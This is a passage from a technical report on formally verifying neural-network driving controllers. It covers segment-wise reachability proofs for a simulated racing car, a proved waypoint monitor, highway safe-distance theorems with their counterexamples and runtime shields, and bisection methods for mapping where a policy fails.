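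Marabou usually solved one-step queries in seconds, two-step queries in minutes and twelve-step queries in hours. Almost three in ten twelve-step queries were still unsolved after twelve hours, although twelve copies of the network contain only 384 ReLUs. Unrolling the network over 2,770 decisions would produce nearly 89,000 ReLUs.

### Returning to a known set

The loop queries work because a deterministic robot repeats its behavior once it returns to an earlier state. A safety proof can use a similar idea with a set of states. If every car that starts in the set returns to it some time later, and none breaks the rule in between, the same proof applies again from there.

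The invented straight-lane car can start anywhere within 0.6 metres of the middle of the lane and 2 degrees of the lane's direction. After eight decisions, it is at most 0.58 metres from the middle and 1.6 degrees off the lane's direction, so it is back within the starting limits, and it never crosses the line in between. The same proof then applies to the next eight decisions, and so on, so it covers a straight lane of any length.

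The verifier must keep its bounds tight enough to show that the cars return. After seven decisions the offset can still be 0.61 metres, so even an exact calculation could not prove their return at that point. The eight-decision proof would also fail if the verifier overestimated the final offset by more than 2 centimetres.

### Five segments and any track

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to turns. It uses the earlier model of the F1/10 racing car, with 21 laser rays, in hallways 1.5 metres wide. A track can be any sequence of five types of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

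Each type has an entry set, which contains the states in which the car may begin the segment, and an exit set, which contains the states in which it may finish. The proof requires three things:

1. Every permitted starting state is in the entry set of the first segment.
2. From every state in a segment's entry set, the car reaches that segment's exit set without touching a wall.
3. Every state in an exit set is also in the entry set of the next segment, whatever type that segment is.

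The proof extends to the whole route by induction. The car begins in the entry set of the first segment. Whenever it is in an entry set, the second condition guarantees that it safely reaches the exit set, and the third guarantees that it is then in the next segment's entry set. It therefore completes every segment. The argument holds for any number of segments in any order, so proofs for five segment types cover all of the almost ten million possible tracks of ten segments.

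The third condition only requires the verifier to compare boxes, which is quick. The second is a closed-loop reachability problem like the single turn of 2020, and Ivanov and colleagues again used Verisig for it. Because every segment starts from its full entry set, the overestimate from one segment does not carry over to the next. Each overestimate only has to be small enough for the computed set to fit inside the exit set.

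Finding suitable sets by hand is difficult, so Ivanov and colleagues used simulation to propose them. Their algorithm begins with small boxes and simulates cars from each entry set. If a car finishes outside the exit set, the algorithm enlarges the exit set to include it, then enlarges the next entry set to match. It stops when the boxes fit all the simulated drives, or fails if a box has to include a state from which the car crashes. Verisig then has to prove the result, since simulation might have missed something. The researchers went through the whole procedure three or four times, with different training rewards, before a proof succeeded.

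Dividing the track also made learning easier. The researchers trained one network for 90-degree right turns and another for 120-degree right turns. They mirrored both networks for left turns and reused the 90-degree network on straights. None of the single networks they trained on an entire track completed a safe lap, even when they were larger.

For straights, one short proof shows that the car gets from the entry set to a smaller set of offsets, headings and speeds. A second shows that from there, the car moves forward and returns to that smaller set. The second proof can be applied repeatedly because the laser readings in a uniform hallway don't depend on how far along it the car is, so the two proofs cover a straight of any length above a minimum.

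### When the segment detector is wrong

A detector made up of six small networks identifies which segment the car is in from the laser readings, and its answer determines which steering network is used. If the proof assumed that the detector was always right, a single error could invalidate it. The wrong steering network might take the car outside the exit set, and the proof for the next segment would no longer apply. The proof would then guarantee nothing about the rest of the route, even if the car happened to complete it.

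Ivanov and colleagues use Verisig to analyze the detector together with the steering networks, so the proof for each segment accounts for the detector's mistakes there. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because a corner beyond the lasers' 5-metre range looks the same as a straight. In their simulations, the detector sometimes chose the wrong type far from a turn, but corrected itself in time.

Accounting for these mistakes makes verification slower. If the readings in a computed set could lead to two different answers from the detector, Verisig has to follow both. The detector also stores its previous answer, so the proof for a segment must hold for any answer it might carry over from the segment before.

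This protection applies only to readings that the sensor model can produce. Deflected laser rays, which caused the crashes of 2020, could now also make the detector choose the wrong network, and the segment proofs do not cover that case.

### What the segment proofs cost

Ivanov and colleagues split the entry set for each turn into 1,000 pieces and verified each piece separately to keep the bounds tight. A branch in the table is a separate case that Verisig had to follow, either because of the detector or because a laser ray might hit more than one wall.

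| Segment | Pieces | Average branches per piece | Average hours per piece | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5,800 |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7,080 |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12,220 |
| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 11,410 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 19 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

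The total is about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each piece ran on one core. The steering networks for left and right turns are mirror images, but the detector is not symmetrical, so each direction needed its own proof. The sharper turns took longer to verify because they require stronger steering and have more open space, where a ray can reach several walls.

Much of the computation is needed because the car's first decision in a segment can be delayed. The car makes a decision every tenth of a second and travels 24 centimetres in that time, so it may make its first decision anywhere in the first 24 centimetres of the segment. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 pieces, and verifying the 90-degree right turn took about 44 hours instead of 5,800.

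The sensors matter even more. The researchers also verified a version of the car that knew its exact position, heading, speed and segment type. Verifying its 90-degree right turn took less than two hours in total, with an entry set almost four times as wide. For this car, then, proving a whole route takes fairly little computation if the policy receives the true state, but a great deal if it has to infer that state from 21 distances.

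The proof for the laser-guided car covers every sequence of segments but only a narrow range of states. The algorithm proposed an entry set that is 8 centimetres wide and requires a heading within about a quarter of a degree of the hallway's direction and a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second. Verisig used a slightly larger set. If a bump turned the car by half a degree as it entered a segment, the car would probably recover, but the proof would not guarantee it.

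The tracks covered by "any sequence" also exclude quick left-right bends. The coordinates of the entry and exit sets imply that a 90-degree turn includes 5 metres of hallway before its inner corner and 6.5 metres after it, so two such corners are at least 11.5 metres apart. All the results are for a simulation model.

### A proof about a monitor

In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues leave the network unverified and prove that a monitor around it is correct. Their vehicle, a light off-road military vehicle called the Polaris MRZR, has to follow a series of waypoints. Each waypoint specifies a position, heading, maximum speed and permitted error. A path is feasible if the vehicle can reach the first waypoint, and if reaching each waypoint within its permitted error guarantees that it can reach the next one. Waypoints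 thus link together like the entry and exit sets of a track.

The proof models the vehicle as a point that can change its steering instantly but cannot turn more tightly than a minimum radius. Instead of the usual position and heading, Kopylov and colleagues track two turning points, the centres of the tightest left and right circles the vehicle could drive. At full lock, one of these points stays still. This turns a complicated question about steering into simple rules about where the two points may lie.

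Suppose the minimum radius is 5 metres and each turning point must finish within 0.34 metres of its target. A vehicle that points in the right direction but is 2 metres to one side of its line must steer across and then straighten out. The rules accept the vehicle if it is 6 metres short of the waypoint and reject it at 5 metres. The tightest S-shaped path to the exact waypoint needs 6 metres, so in this case the rules allow nearly everything the vehicle could do.

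Kopylov and colleagues proved two theorems with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with both software and continuous motion:

- If the vehicle is in a safe state and its command passes a certain check, it remains in a safe state while it carries out that command.
- In every safe state, either the vehicle has reached the waypoint or there is at least one command that passes the check.

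Here a safe state is one from which the vehicle can still reach the waypoint. The monitor checks each command from the network and substitutes a safe command if the check fails. Another tool, ModelPlex, generates the monitor automatically from the proof. The check consists of a few inequalities, so it takes almost no computing time. The guarantee has no time limit and holds for a network of any size. Retraining the network does not require a new proof, whereas the segment proofs of Ivanov and colleagues apply only to the networks they analyzed.

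The proof does not cover the separate planner, which has to choose waypoints that avoid obstacles. The theorems also don't guarantee that the vehicle arrives, since a vehicle that stops in a safe state remains safe. The second theorem shows that a safe command exists for some length of time, but that time could be shorter than the interval between a real controller's decisions. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the controller can act at any instant.

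A monitor that is too strict can also make a vehicle less useful. The first definition of a feasible waypoint ruled out too many of the existing planner's waypoints, so Kopylov and colleagues relaxed it and proved the new version. The whole proof took several person-months.

In a simple simulation, an early network reached more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the monitor also worked. The real MRZR responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so the researchers retrained the network on a more realistic model. The team that tested the new network reported informally that it appeared to follow paths more closely than the vehicle's original controller. But the monitor still depended on a model with instant steering, so the researchers could not use it on the real vehicle.

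## What can be proved once there is traffic?

The hallway walls and waypoints in the previous section are fixed, but other drivers brake, accelerate and change lanes. A proof about driving in traffic therefore holds only while its assumptions about those drivers are true.

A proof that assumes only physical limits on how other vehicles move works only for very short plans. Suppose a vehicle can accelerate at up to 11.5 m/s² in any direction, about the most that good tyres allow on a dry road. After 0.4 seconds, it can be 0.9 metres from where it would have been at constant speed. After two seconds, it can be 23 metres away, which is more than the width of three lanes, so a few nearby vehicles could block every path. Researchers have therefore either restricted the problem to a single lane, where a rule about following distance is enough, or planned only a few seconds ahead and assumed that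 other drivers obey traffic law.

### Two cars in one lane

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) took the single-lane approach to the ABZ 2025 conference's case study, in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway and must not hit other cars. The simulator is highway-env, a simple environment for training driving policies.

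Their model covers one straight lane with two cars. The network drives one of them, known as the ego car, and the other is either ahead of it or behind it. There is no steering, and no car can enter or leave the lane. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed.
- The other car may brake or accelerate as it likes, up to fixed limits, and may change its mind at any moment.
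- The ego car makes a decision at least once every *T* seconds, though the intervals may vary.
- The ego car's brakes always deliver at least a guaranteed minimum, which may be weaker than the other car's hardest braking.

### A logic for programs that move

Prebet and colleagues wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, or dL. In dL, a system is a program whose steps can be ordinary commands or periods of motion that follow differential equations. A step can also choose any value from a range. The other driver enters the model in this way, because the program sets that car's acceleration to an arbitrary permitted number and the proof has to work for all of them. The highway program repeats three steps:

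1. The other car picks any permitted acceleration.
2. The ego car picks an acceleration that passes a safety check, or brakes if its choice fails. It may skip this step if its last decision was less than *T* seconds ago.
3. Both cars move for a while, but no longer than until the ego car's next decision is due.

If *α* is a program and *φ* a property, the formula [*α*]*φ* means that *φ* is true after every possible run of *α*. The theorem for a car ahead has the form "if the cars start far enough apart, then [highway program] they have not collided". Since the program may repeat its steps any number of times, the theorem covers drives of any length.

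KeYmaera X, the proof checker that Kopylov and colleagues used for their waypoint monitor, confirms this theorem in about 15 seconds. The proof uses symbols instead of specific numbers, so the result holds for every top speed, reaction time and braking strength that satisfies the assumptions.

### The safe distance

The safety check compares the places where the two cars would stop. A car that brakes steadily at *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. In the worst case, the car ahead immediately brakes at its maximum rate *B*, and from speed *w* it travels *w*²/(2*B*) before it stops.

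The ego car may not react for *T* seconds. If it accelerates at *a* during that time, it covers *vT* + ½*aT*² and reaches the speed *v* + *aT*. Only then does it start to brake, with the guaranteed minimum *b*. To avoid a collision, the gap between the bumpers must be larger than

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

The case study's specification suggested the same formula, which comes from a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Comparing stopping points is enough because the model lets the car ahead brake at least as hard as *b*, so the gap is smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped.

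As an invented example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the ego car decides once a second. The ego car can accelerate at 5 m/s² and can always brake at 5 m/s² or more. The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and at that rate it stops in 56 metres.

| Ego car's command | Distance it travels before stopping | Gap it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 90 m | 34 m |
| Hold speed | 30 + 90 = 120 m | 64 m |
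| Accelerate | 32.5 + 122.5 = 155 m | 99 m |

With a gap of 80 metres, the ego car may brake or hold its speed but must not accelerate. If the gap is less than 34 metres, no command can guarantee safety, so the theorem excludes such starting positions.

### Why the proof covers trips of any length

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every repetition of the program preserves. Here the invariant says, in essence, that the ego car could still stop in time if it braked now. The proof considers what the ego car might do next:

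- If it brakes, its stopping point does not move forward. The stopping point of the car ahead cannot move back, because the calculation already assumes the hardest possible braking. The ego car can therefore still stop in time.
- If it holds its speed or accelerates, the check has already set aside enough distance for the next *T* seconds. When the next decision is due, braking is still enough.

In the example with a gap of 80 metres, suppose the ego car holds its speed and the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. One second later, the car ahead has slowed to 22 metres per second and the gap is 76 metres. Holding speed would now need a gap of 90 metres, but braking needs only 60, so the ego car has to brake. It stops 16 metres behind the other car.

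The highway car never leaves the set that the invariant describes, whereas the straight-lane car in the previous section left its starting set for a few decisions.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are right. If the ego car holds its speed at a gap of 64 metres and the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the ego car may hit it at about 38 km/h despite following the rule throughout.

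The model never requires a car behind the ego car to brake, so the ego car may have to accelerate to avoid a collision. Suppose the top speed is 40 metres per second and a car already at that speed approaches from behind. The ego car needs two seconds to accelerate from 30 to 40 metres per second, and the gap shrinks by 10 metres in that time. Prebet and colleagues proved a second theorem for this case by viewing the road from a frame that moves at the top speed, in which accelerating to that speed looks like braking to a stop. But the two theorems cover separate cases, and neither applies when one car is ahead and another is behind. The first may then require the ego car to brake while the second requires it to accelerate.

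### From the theorem to a query on the network

The theorem applies to any controller that passes the safety check. To use it for a network, Prebet and colleagues have a verifier search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's choice fails the check. The network in the case study scores three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate), and the car takes the one with the highest score. Braking always passes when the other car is ahead, so the verifier only needs to search for a state in which the network holds speed or accelerates when the gap is too small. In the example, holding speed with a gap of 50 metres would be a counterexample.

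This query concerns one decision at a time, so it is open-loop, but because of the theorem an UNSAT answer would be a closed-loop guarantee for a trip of any length. The verifier does not have to follow the car from one decision to the next, so its overestimates cannot accumulate as they did in the racing-car proofs. The hard part becomes finding and proving the invariant, which people have to do. This worked for two cars in one lane, but a comparable formula is unlikely to exist for a policy that steers through a city from camera images.

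The safe-distance formula contains squares of the speeds, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a verifier that accepts such polynomial conditions. When a property fails, NCubeV can list every region of counterexamples instead of stopping at the first.

The query would also be UNSAT for a network that always brakes and soon stops on the highway, so an UNSAT result would not mean that the policy drives well.

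### Both networks failed

The first network had two layers of 256 ReLUs. Prebet and colleagues recorded no crashes in 1,000 ordinary simulations, but NCubeV found 14,917 counterexample regions. A counterexample is a state in which the other car could cause a crash by braking hard, though it may not do so. When they ran simulations from these states, they found 538 crashes with the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The ego car could have avoided all 538 by braking.

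They then trained a second network to handle emergency stops. During training, a car had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop in each round of decisions, and four fifths of the starting states satisfied the invariant. They gave this network only two layers of 16 ReLUs to make it easier to verify.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 tests with emergency stops | 996 | 0 |
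| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes found from them, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from them, emergency stops | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The better training clearly helped in the tests, but it did not produce a network that satisfied the property. The numbers of regions and of crashes found from them cannot be used to rank the two networks, because the queries were different and a region may be large or tiny. The first query involved one other car. The second allowed up to four cars ahead, but also assumed that each was slower than the one in front of it and gave every car the same braking strength.

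### Where the simulator and the specification disagreed

Prebet and colleagues traced many of the failures to differences between the case study's written specification and its simulator. The most basic difference was in how the actions worked. In the specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the supplied configuration it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. Because a proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car, the researchers changed the configuration and trained their own networks.

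Other differences affected what the networks could learn. The simulated traffic follows a formula designed for studying congestion, in which the car ahead rarely brakes hard. The ego car always has its full braking power in the simulator, but the specification allows for less. The simulator also seems to start cars from only a small part of the permitted states. A network trained there gets little practice in responding with weak brakes when the car ahead stops suddenly.

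One difference was in how the simulator moves cars. It uses short time steps and treats speed as constant within each one, so at ten steps a second, a car that brakes from 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres too far. This error explains 181 of the second network's crashes in normal traffic and 40 of those with emergency stops. In all of these, the ego car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the theorem rules out. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

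Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not reliable for training safe controllers. They admit that they always assumed the formal model was right and the simulator wrong, which will not be true in every project. The same problem can arise in the ordinary software around a network, such as the code that turned "brake" into a target speed. Nenchev, Imrie and Gerasimou (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, try to address this by verifying the controller's code directly, before the car drives.

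### Checking actions while the car drives

An unsafe network can still drive if its actions are checked. Prebet and colleagues checked them against the condition from their theorem. A monitor that replaced each unsafe action with braking reduced the first network's crashes in the emergency-stop tests from 996 in 1,000 to none. In normal traffic, the monitor lowered the average reward from 17.63 to 16.72. A shield, which instead picks the network's highest-scoring safe action, also prevented every crash and did not lower the reward.

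A rule that is too cautious can slow the car far more. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, put a similar check around the networks supplied with the same case study. With one of these networks, the car covered an average of 0.97 kilometres in 100 seconds on a single lane without crashing. When the check enforced the safe-distance formula once a second, the distance fell to 0.89 kilometres. With a stricter version, which always assumed that the ego car was at top speed and the car ahead was stationary, it fell to only 80 metres. The researchers also tried a rule that made the car speed up when the road ahead was clear, which raised the distance to 1.44 kilometres but overruled the network in 40 per cent of decisions.

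Across all their tests, Bombarda and colleagues counted 210 crashes in 400 runs without the check and one in 800 runs with it. Of the 210, 200 came from networks whose training had rewarded them for crashing. The one crash with the check happened on a three-lane road, where the ego car could observe only the four closest vehicles ahead and detected the one in its own lane too late. The researchers proved that the check gives the commands its rules prescribe, but not that these commands prevent collisions. If their simulator used the supplied configuration, the command to slow down did not always slow the car.

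### Predicting where other vehicles could be

With several lanes, a following distance is not enough, because vehicles can also approach from the side. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, handle this by computing reachable sets for all the vehicles while the car is driving. Their policy proposes a plan for the next two seconds and makes a new one every 0.4 seconds. A safety layer processes each plan as follows:

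1. It predicts every position that each other vehicle could occupy during the two seconds. The prediction allows for any movement within the vehicle's physical limits, then removes movements that break traffic rules, such as reversing or, for certain vehicles, coming too close to the ego car.
2. It computes a set of states from which the ego car could stay safe indefinitely after the two seconds, for example by keeping enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front.
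3. It computes the ego car's own reachable set and removes all states that might involve a collision.
4. Within what remains, it finds the plan that is closest to the policy's proposal and ends in the set from step 2.

If step 4 finds no plan, the car continues with its previous plan, which the layer has already checked and which ends in a safe state. This gives the method its unlimited time horizon. As with the invariant, the car always has a safe option before it commits to a new plan.

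Wang and Althoff call their guarantee "legal safety" because it holds only if the other drivers follow the rules. When the software detects that a driver has broken a rule, it drops the assumption that the driver will follow that rule. There may then be no safe plan left, in which case an emergency controller brakes or accelerates as hard as it can once the old plan runs out.

The assumed values matter as much here as in a single lane. Wang and Althoff assume that every car can brake at up to 11.5 m/s² and that the ego car reacts in 0.3 seconds. For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, the safe distance at the end of a plan is then only 9 metres. If a wet road limited the ego car to 8 m/s² but the car ahead could still brake at 11.5 m/s², the safe distance would be 26 metres.

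### What happened in recorded traffic

Wang and Althoff tested the method on 2,816 scenes of 40 seconds each, taken from drone recordings of German highways. In each scene they removed one real car and gave its starting position and destination to the simulated ego car. They first replaced the policy with random commands as a hard test of the safety layer.

| Outcome with random commands | Share of scenes |
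|---|---|
| No safe plan from the starting state | 17.6% |
| Another vehicle caused a collision | 11.5% |
| Ego car reached its destination | 23.8% |
| Time ran out | 47.1% |

The ego car never caused a collision or left the road, either here or while a policy was learning with the safety layer. That policy also learned faster than one without the layer. But the ego car was still involved in a collision in about one in seven of the scenes that could begin. Many of these were probably rear-end collisions, since the recorded vehicles repeat their original movements and cannot react when the ego car drives differently from the real driver. Under legal safety, such collisions are the other driver's fault, but a passenger could still be hurt.

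In some scenes the layer finds no safe starting plan, possibly because real drivers follow more closely than the method permits. The layer can also miss a safe plan that exists, because it replaces its set of safe final states with a simpler shape that covers about 92 per cent of that set on average.

The safety layer took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans, so this version was too slow for a real car. A late result is not necessarily dangerous, because the car still has a checked plan to follow. Wang and Althoff expect the layer to run faster without its Python interfaces.

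They also compared their prediction with an earlier method that only accounts for vehicles in the ego car's lane braking as hard as possible. In one example, both were adequate for 0.4 seconds, but after one second the earlier method had missed a car changing lanes. In tests with random commands, the earlier method caused more accidents as the plans got longer, while the new one caused none at any length.

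### A proof beforehand or a check on the road

| | Prebet and colleagues | Wang and Althoff |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the proof | every decision of one network is safe | each two-second plan is safe and leaves a safe way to continue |
| When the work happens | before driving, and again after retraining | every 0.4 seconds while driving |
| Traffic | one lane, one car ahead or behind | several lanes with surrounding vehicles |
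| Assumed of other drivers | they stay in lane, within limits on speed, braking and acceleration | they stay within physical limits and obey traffic rules |
| Result | SAT for both networks | no collisions caused by the ego car |
| Cost to driving | none from the verifier, but the policy must keep long gaps by itself | the layer changes unsafe plans and needs a fast computer |

Checking the policy on the road has so far achieved more than proving it safe beforehand, mainly because the check, like the waypoint monitor, does not need the policy to be safe. It can even supervise a policy that produces random commands. A proof beforehand would remove the need for a computer that can overrule the policy, but Prebet and colleagues did not obtain one even for a network with 32 ReLUs. Both methods take the positions and speeds of the other cars as given, so neither covers the case where a camera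 fails to detect a vehicle.

Neither guarantee covers a common highway danger, a car cutting in too close. Suppose the ego car from the invented example follows another at 80 metres, and a third car moves into the gap 20 metres ahead of the ego car. At equal speeds the ego car needs 34 metres to be sure of stopping, so it is now in a state that the theorem excludes. The single-lane model has no third car. Wang and Althoff's prediction can leave out such a move because the move breaks the safe-distance rule. Their layer would respond once it detected the violation, possibly too late.

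### Lane changes, intersections and pedestrians

Recent work on more complicated traffic mostly relies on checks made while the car is driving. *DualShield* (2026) computes in advance the states from which the ego car could not prevent a collision if a human driver made the worst possible moves. It treats the two cars as opponents in a game, each responding to the other, rather than predicting all of the human's movements independently of the ego car's. The calculation uses only the cars' relative positions and motion, so the software can look up the stored result in many situations.

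*SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets to check the decisions of a large language model. It uses the full set of possible movements to rule out collisions, and the most likely movement of the vehicle ahead to check rules such as the following distance. As a fallback, the car must be able to reach a state that stays safe indefinitely. On a highway, it can do this by handing over to an adaptive cruise controller that has its own proof. A single-lane theorem like that of Prebet and colleagues could therefore serve as the last step of a check that covers several lanes.

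When a proof is infeasible, statistical methods can still provide some evidence. *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) models a highway with one controlled vehicle among unpredictable others. It uses statistical model checking to estimate, from simulated runs, how well the vehicle withstands disturbances.

Intersections have received less convincing guarantees than highways. Wang and Althoff say their method works in any traffic situation, but they tested it only on highways. In their overview of earlier work on reinforcement learning, they credit only one intersection method with a guarantee that holds indefinitely. Several others offer only a probability of safety or no guarantee.

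None of these guarantees has been shown to work among pedestrians, and it is hard to find a useful assumption about how pedestrians will move. A person who can walk at 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 4 metres after two seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time, so it would have to slow down for almost everyone near the kerb. Assuming that people on the pavement stay there would let the car keep moving, but the proof would then not cover a child who runs into the road.

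## How do SAT and UNSAT answers locate the failure regions?

Each SAT or UNSAT answer applies to the whole set in the query, so an engineer can find where a policy fails by repeating the query on different sets, first by stage and then by range of inputs.

### What one stage implies about another

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, set out the underlying rule. Suppose an engineer narrows a query by shrinking its input set, its set of forbidden outputs, or both, and leaves the network unchanged. If the original query was UNSAT, the narrower one is UNSAT too. With the property fixed, only the input set can change, and three things follow:

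- UNSAT on a set also holds for every subset.
- SAT on a set also holds for every larger set that contains it.
- If neither set contains the other, the answer for one does not determine the answer for the other.

Queries on the curvature policy returned UNSAT for [0, 0.2] and [0, 0.5] and SAT for [0, 1]. The query on [0, 0.2] was unnecessary, since [0, 0.5] contains it. The other two answers together show that every violation lies above 0.5. A query on [0.5, 1] alone would also have returned SAT, but it would not have ruled out violations on gentler bends.

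The engineer's definitions determine whether the four driving stages contain one another. A set of readings taken only inside junctions does not include the straight road, so the two stages could have any combination of answers. If the "one turn" set also includes the roads before and after the junction, it can contain the whole straight-road set. A traffic set that includes cases with no vehicles nearby also contains the empty roads. If the stages are nested this way, UNSAT in traffic would make all four stages UNSAT, and SAT on the straight road would make all four SAT.

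Suppose the stages are nested, and the verifier returns UNSAT for a policy on straights and SAT on turns. Every violation then involves something that the turn stage added. This could be sharper curvature, a wider range of headings or, often, a command to turn. An engineer can separate these factors by adding them one at a time. If the query becomes SAT when the car receives the command to turn but is still on the straight approach, curvature is not needed for the failure. The SAT answer also doesn't show how many turns go wrong.

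In closed-loop verification, the set contains starting states, and the answer also depends on the length of the drive. A car that crashes within 70 decisions has also crashed within 700, so SAT also holds for longer drives from the same starting states, and UNSAT for shorter ones. The mistake that causes a crash may come earlier on the road. For example, a policy could stay in its lane on the straight but enter the corner so far to one side that no steering can get the car round. UNSAT on the straight and SAT on the turn could then lead the engineer to retrain the policy on the turn, when the mistake was made on the straight.

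Simulation testing uses a similar idea of difficulty. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), one scenario is harder than another if success in it implies success in the other. Nested sets meet this condition automatically, but separate driving tasks may not, as Khanzada and Kwon's results on right turns showed. The evaluation also distinguishes "potentially safe" scenarios, in which every vehicle has some safe way to drive. In other scenarios, an accident may happen whatever the policy does. A map of failure regions should leave these out, or engineers may look for a fault that no training could remove.

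### No policy has gone through all four stages

These inferences hold only if the policy is the same at every stage. In the 2017 CARLA tests, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same policy on all four tasks without tuning it for any of them, but they tested it in simulated driving, not with a verifier. No published study appears to have used a verifier on one driving policy at all four stages.

The evidence comes instead from separate studies with different policies, sensors and properties. Ghalan and colleagues checked camera policies on straights and bends, but a hand-written controller drove through both intersections. Prebet and colleagues checked highway networks that handled traffic but did not steer. An UNSAT answer for the camera policy and a SAT answer for the highway network therefore cannot show that traffic made the difference. The racing car of Ivanov and colleagues comes closest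 to covering the full range, with proofs for straights, turns and whole tracks, but its controller combines several networks and the car drove without traffic.

### From one counterexample to a region

A counterexample is a single point, and its position depends on the solver. For the curvature policy on [0, 1], Reluplex stopped at *k* = 0.6 and the mixed-integer solver returned *k* = 1. These two points don't show that the policy fails everywhere between them. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) points out that two networks can both be SAT even when one has a small violating area around its counterexample and the other has many such areas, spread widely.

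*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) finds the whole failure region by running two queries on each set of inputs. The usual query searches for an input that violates the property, and the opposite query searches for one that obeys it. If the usual query is UNSAT, no input in the set fails, and if the opposite query is UNSAT, every input fails. If both are SAT, the set contains both kinds of input, so the method cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half.

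For the curvature policy, the bisection runs as follows:

| Set of *k* | Search for a violation | Search for an obedient input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | SAT | SAT | mixed, cut at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | UNSAT | not needed | no input fails |
| [0.5, 1] | SAT | SAT | mixed, cut at 0.75 |
| [0.75, 1] | SAT | UNSAT | every input fails |
| [0.5, 0.75] | SAT | SAT | mixed, cut at 0.625 |
| [0.625, 0.75] | SAT | UNSAT | every input fails |
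| [0.5, 0.625] | SAT | SAT | mixed, cut at 0.5625 |
| [0.5, 0.5625] | UNSAT | not needed | no input fails |
| [0.5625, 0.625] | SAT | SAT | mixed |

After sixteen queries, the edge of the failure region must lie between 0.5625 and 0.625, and the true edge is at 0.6. The violating share of the whole set is between 37.5 and 43.75 per cent, and the true share is 40 per cent. Ten more cuts would narrow the gap around the edge to about 0.00006.

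Running the policy at the midpoints would also have led to 0.6, with far less computation. But the UNSAT answers also rule out a second failure region, for example between 0.2 and 0.21, which the midpoint runs could have missed.

The engineer can also repeat the bisection with different limits on understeer to draw contours that separate slight failures from serious ones. Violations of 0.3 or more begin at *k* = 0.6, and violations of 0.9 or more begin at *k* = 0.8.

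The method needs a verifier that is both sound and complete. Marzari and colleagues warn that the final count may be too high if the verifier is incomplete.

Bisection repeats much of its work, because each query covers part of a set that the solver has already searched. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid some of this repetition by recording contradictory ReLU states, as NeuralSAT does, and reusing the record in later queries. For example, no violation is possible on [0, 1] while the cutback unit is off. The same must be true on every smaller piece of [0, 1], so later queries can skip that case. They added this method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks, including verification by splitting the input set. It made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

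The records carry over only from larger sets to smaller ones, so an engineer would have to start with the largest set and work down to reuse them, rather than start with straight roads and work up to turns. For example, on [0, 0.5] the solver can rule out every case in which the cutback unit has a positive output, but on [0, 1] those are exactly the cases that contain the violations.

### Why a complete map is expensive

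With one input and one edge, each round of bisection leaves a single mixed piece, but with two inputs the edge is a line that crosses more pieces as they get smaller. In the straight-lane example from the start of this report, the violating inputs formed a triangle that covered an eighth of the set. Its slanted edge crosses 4 cells of a 4 × 4 grid, 8 of an 8 × 8 grid and 16 of a 16 × 16 grid. Each time the cell width halves, the uncertain area halves but the number of mixed cells doubles.

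With ten inputs, halving every cell's width multiplies the number of mixed cells by about 2⁹ = 512. A policy that reads hundreds of laser distances has far too many inputs for this method.

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs exactly is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. To make the count finite, they limit each input value to a fixed number of decimal places. With two decimal places, their small example network has 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, of which 8,951 violate the property, giving a violation rate of 87.7 per cent.

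### Estimating the violating share

Marzari and colleagues also offer a faster, approximate method called CountingProVe. It samples some violating inputs, splits the set at the samples' median value along one input dimension, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining set is small enough to count exactly, then scales the count back up.

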